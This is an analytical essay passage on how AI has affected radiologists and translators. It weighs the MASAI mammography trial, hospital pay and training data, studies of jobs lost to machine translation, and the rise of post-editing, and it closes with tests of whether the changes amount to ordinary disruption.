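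Hinton's forecast about jobs was wrong. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's article, reports that American hospitals offered 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than in 2024. Average pay had reached $520,000, up 48% since 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly 35% over the same decade, so pay rose by about 10% after inflation. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so a doctor who started that training in 2016 would have qualified around the time Hinton expected the job to disappear.

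By 2025, American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, but only 48% of radiologists used any AI. That figure, like the Census Bureau's count of firms that use AI, counts occasional and constant users together.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on what such software can do in practice comes from breast screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist then read the scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The program also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

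About 90% of the scans in the software group went to a single reader, so 100 women needed about 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the actual reduction in reading workload as 44.2%, and also gives the detection rates below. The other results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

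| Result | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, are cancers that doctors diagnose between two rounds of screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They matter because their number would rise if a method saved radiologists time but missed dangerous tumours.

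The trial was designed to show that the software method was not much worse, with a limit of 20% more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with the software, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method stayed within the limit. ecancer and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) both present the 12% as a reduction that the software achieved. This overstates the result, because chance could easily explain a difference of this size.

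The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs some care too. Sensitivity is

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

which for the software group is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. The figure goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, even if those cancers would never have made anyone ill. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates imply roughly 74 extra cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may have saved lives, or it may have led to treatment that some women did not need.

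*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the more hopeful view, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found fewer invasive interval cancers in the software group (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). These findings are encouraging, but the published results do not include deaths.

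National screening programmes have had similar results outside a trial. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, and reading work fell by a third, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

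### What kept radiologists in work

In the MASAI trial, AI reduced the reading of mammograms by 44%, but the saving across all of a radiologist's work would be much smaller. Radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images, and much of the rest talking to patients, teaching and doing administrative work. If software cut all image reading by 44%, it would free about 16% of a radiologist's time (0.36 × 0.44). Most hospitals would save less, because AI saved time in MASAI mainly by replacing a second reader, and most scans have only one. In a Korean screening study with single readers, AI helped find 13.8% more cancers, but a radiologist still read every scan.

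Many products are also narrow. A program that finds pneumonia does not check for broken ribs, so a hospital would need dozens of programs to cover what one radiologist does, plus someone to look for everything else. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans unlike those it was trained on.

Licensing, liability and payment all favour keeping a doctor involved. American states license people, not programs, to practise medicine. If software cleared a scan on its own and missed a tumour, the hospital would have to defend a decision no doctor had made. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, pays doctors a fee for interpreting scans, so a hospital that left the doctor out would save on salaries but could lose the fee.

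Some hospital executives think the rules are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI, according to AuntMinnie's rebuttal, *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients*. He has an obvious financial reason to want this, but some evidence supports his claim. In another prospective trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI reading mammograms on its own found about as many cancers as two radiologists.

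Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes a narrower claim by David Lubarsky, another hospital chief executive, that AI is right 99.97% of the time about low-risk patients whose scans are essentially negative. This is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody knows that a scan is negative until somebody has read it. A program that called every scan clear would be right about every negative one. A hospital would need to know how often the software clears a scan that shows disease.

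Working with AI is also difficult for radiologists. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, told Knowable Magazine that even a program that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes that people would not. The radiologist then has to judge each of the program's decisions, which uses up some of the time saved.

Finally, radiologists have more scans to read. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that screening programmes are short of radiologists and that new guidelines extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies. If software did save 16% of radiologists' time, a 19% rise in work would be enough to keep them all employed.

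### Neural machine translation

Machine translation is much older than radiology AI. IBM demonstrated a system in 1954. Google Translate began in 2006 with a statistical method that used large collections of human translations to find which words and phrases usually correspond. In 2016 Google switched to a neural network that uses the whole sentence to choose each word, and the translations became much more natural.

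For some years this seemed to do translators little harm. The OECD found that the number of language professionals in the United States had almost tripled in 20 years and that better machine translation did not replace them between 2015 and 2019. In June 2024, Michigan Public's radio piece *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* (2024) discussed why translators still had so much work.

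### The missing jobs

An occupation can grow and still be smaller than it would have been without machine translation. In a 2025 study from Oxford University, Llanos-Paredes and Frey looked for this effect in 695 local labour markets across the United States. They used Google searches to measure local interest in Google Translate, and compared areas with high and low interest after 2010, when Google released the app. Translator employment grew more slowly where interest was higher. Employers there also advertised fewer jobs that required foreign languages, including Spanish, Chinese and German.

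*AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (Coconote, 2025), a weak source because it is a set of automatically generated lecture notes, reports that each 1% increase in the use of machine translation was associated with a drop of 0.7 percentage points in translator employment growth. In a city with 1,000 translators and expected growth of 5%, a 1% increase in use would mean 43 new jobs instead of 50. Frey's *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills* estimates that about 28,000 translator jobs were not created nationally between 2010 and 2023, or just over 2,000 a year.

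A simple comparison of places could mislead in either direction. A city with many recent immigrants may have both more translators and more people who search for Google Translate. A shortage of translators could also lead people to use the app, rather than the reverse. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects translators' jobs only by changing how much people use Google Translate. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Both support their conclusion, although nobody can fully prove that an instrument affects the outcome in no other way.

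In *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, Gomes reports a translation company founder's objection that searches for Google Translate don't reflect how the industry works. He sells translation software, but his objection is reasonable because agencies mostly use professional tools that don't show up in Google searches. Remote work is another problem. If a firm in Boston drops a translator who lives in Milwaukee, the lost job appears in the wrong city, which would tend to hide the effect.

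The figure of 28,000 is less certain than the local pattern. Jobs grew more slowly in some cities than in others, but some of the work may have moved from one city to another. Turning these differences into a national total requires assuming what would have happened if nobody had used machine translation.

*Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, a study of a freelance platform, avoids some of these problems. It used Google's 2016 switch as a natural experiment. Translation jobs on the platform fell considerably for the languages the new system covered, and standardised work declined more than creative work. The study followed transactions by language, so it didn't matter where the translator lived. Together, the two studies make it likely that machine translation reduced demand for translators, even while their total number was rising.

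### Correcting the machine's translation

Since then the number of translators has started to fall. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reported in 2026 that translators' share of American employment was almost 20% below its peak, and that their numbers had fallen markedly over the previous five years. For the first time, their typical wages were consistently below the economy-wide average. These data cover only employees. Freelancers have probably done worse, since new translation projects on large online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

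The work has changed too. Many agencies now machine-translate a text first and pay a translator to correct it, which the trade calls post-editing. One large subtitling agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it made this change. A translator would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same hourly pay. But Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, says thorough checking is two or three times harder than translating from scratch, because he has to examine the original and the machine translation together.

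Many experienced translators refuse post-editing work, and less skilled people take it. That could make the machine's errors less likely to be caught. Some companies have stopped using post-editors altogether. Cambrian News' *The human touch* reports that Harlequin France, a romance publisher, announced it would end its freelance translators' contracts and use AI.

Individual losses can be severe. In CNN Portugal's *A Inteligência Artificial está a tirar-me o emprego* (2026), Timothy McKeon, who translated into Irish for European Union institutions, said he had lost about 70% of his income. In a 2024 survey by the British Society of Authors, more than a third of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said their income had fallen because of it. These shares may be too high, because people who have lost work may be more likely to respond. In a French survey described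 in Arab48's *تراجع الفرص وانخفاض الأجور* (2026), 79% of translators thought AI threatened to replace some or all of their work. This is weaker evidence than reported losses because it is a forecast, and forecasts can be wrong, as Hinton's was about radiologists.

Company accounts are consistent with this. *AI’s Improved Accuracy Squeezes Translation Industry in Japan* reports that the combined sales of 100 Japanese firms fell by 9.7% between the 2022 and 2025 financial years, while their profits fell by 70.7%. This gap suggests that prices fell much faster than the firms could cut costs.

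China is a partial exception. According to an industry report described in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026), machines alone handled nearly 30% of translation tasks in 2025, and people corrected machine output in about 40%. The workforce still grew by 0.9%, to almost 6.9 million. The industry's output fell that year, although the official count leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation.

### Why did the outcomes differ?

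The number of people an occupation needs depends on

volume of work × human hours per item

and AI can affect both. Cheaper translation means that people translate more, including web pages and emails that nobody would have paid a translator to handle. This extra volume creates jobs only if each item still needs some human time. When a machine does the whole job, no amount of growth helps. Rising demand can therefore protect radiologists while doing little for translators, because almost every scan still requires a doctor and most texts do not require a translator.

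Growth in demand thus can't be the whole explanation, and the cases within each profession help to separate the others.

| Work | Must a qualified person approve it? | Cost of an error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hospital scans | Yes | High | Record demand and pay |
| Second reading of mammograms | One reader remains | High | Software replaced most second readings in a trial |
| Translations for courts | Often | High | A robust market in 2023 |
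| Television subtitles | No | Low | One large agency cut its rate by 70% |

Where errors are serious, buyers demand evidence before they replace a person with software. This delays replacement but does not by itself prevent it, because good evidence can eventually support the change. A missed cancer is among the most serious errors, yet Swedish hospitals could safely let software replace many second readings of mammograms once a trial had tested the method.

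Rules about who must approve the work seem to matter more. Chemjobber (2023) quotes a journalist's account of a legal translator working in Spanish and English. Some of the translator's documents go to courts and agencies that require an expert's approval. EU institutions must also publish laws in Irish, but that rule does not guarantee McKeon a job. A Wisconsin bill would let courts use machine translation in civil and criminal cases, though interpreters had helped to block it up to early 2026. If such a law passed and courts still hired interpreters, regulation would be a weaker explanation than it looks now.

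The outcome also depends on how easily the machine's part of the job can be separated from the rest. A translation agency can run a whole text through a machine and send the result to any freelancer in the world. In radiology, reading a scan is harder to separate from advising other doctors and dealing with patients. Breast screening fits this explanation well. It is the part of radiology most like translation, since a radiologist reads a long series of similar images without needing to meet the patient, and it is also where software has saved the most human work.

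Approval rules and how easily the work can be divided therefore probably explain most of the difference, with growth in demand adding to radiologists' advantage. A comparison of only two occupations can't establish this firmly. The rules may also exist partly because errors can do serious harm, which makes the separate effects even harder to measure.

Radiologists may simply be at an earlier stage than translators. In 2019 translation had also been growing for years, even though machines did much of translators' central task. Radiologists' record pay in 2025 is good evidence against Hinton's five-year forecast, but it doesn't show that their jobs will be safe in 2035, especially if regulators allow software to clear scans on its own.

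### What would have looked different?

Both cases look like ordinary disruption so far. Hospitals have adopted AI in radiology slowly enough for researchers to run large trials first, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Signs of more than ordinary disruption would have included a collapse in radiology training places and pay soon after 2017, or a rise in missed cancers as hospitals removed radiologists faster than anyone could test the software.

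Translators have been displaced, but mostly at a familiar pace. If their share of employment fell by 20% in five years, it fell by a little over 4% a year. Retirement and lower recruitment could account for some of that, but at that rate some translators would probably still lose work. Training is also changing. The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, one of the best-known schools for translators, will close its residential graduate programmes in 2027, and the Welsh translators' association has added a task on correcting AI output to its exams.

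The strongest evidence for a more abrupt change is that online translation projects halved in two years, but it would be more convincing alongside figures for other freelance work. For example, if other online projects had fallen by 40%, translation would have done only about 17% worse than the rest. Evidence of a new kind of risk would also have to go beyond job losses. One sign would be bad translations harming people because courts or hospitals could no longer find anyone competent to check them.

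### The dates and the tests

Here "harm" means measured displacement of workers.

| Date | Radiologists | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2017 for pneumonia on chest X-rays; not shown for the whole job | 2016 for natural-sounding neural translation; cruder systems were in wide use by 2010 |
| First harm | None measured | Slower job growth from about 2010, by inference; falling numbers from about 2021 |
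| First rule | None on displacement; medical licensing and device rules already applied | None on displacement |
| Effective control | Not needed so far | Not shown |

By 2026, the adaptation lag for translators had reached about five years, counting from when their numbers began to fall, or about 16 years, counting from the start of the slowdown. Liu's idea of reporting latency applies, since the study that estimated the missing jobs came out 15 years after the slowdown began.

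Translators' lost work probably passes the **dependence** test, because work fell most in the languages and places where people used machine translation. The test can't be applied to radiologists, because they have no measured displacement.

There is little evidence of control failure in either profession. In the MASAI trial, reducing the second reading did not make screening meaningfully worse. Translators' skill never protected their jobs, and courts that require expert approval still get it. Cheap post-editing may be weakening quality control elsewhere, but nobody has measured how much harm this causes.

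The **legal fit** of existing rules does not suggest a new risk in either profession. Those rules cover medical software and the doctors who use it, and the law has never given translators a general right to keep work that a machine can do. Whether developers may train software on copyrighted translations is a real legal question, but it is more about who owns the translations than about translators losing work.

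Neither case meets the **speed** test. Governments had more than a decade to help translators retrain, and there is still time to decide when radiology software may work alone. By these tests, translators have experienced ordinary disruption, which has hurt some of them badly, and radiologists have so far mostly gained a tool.
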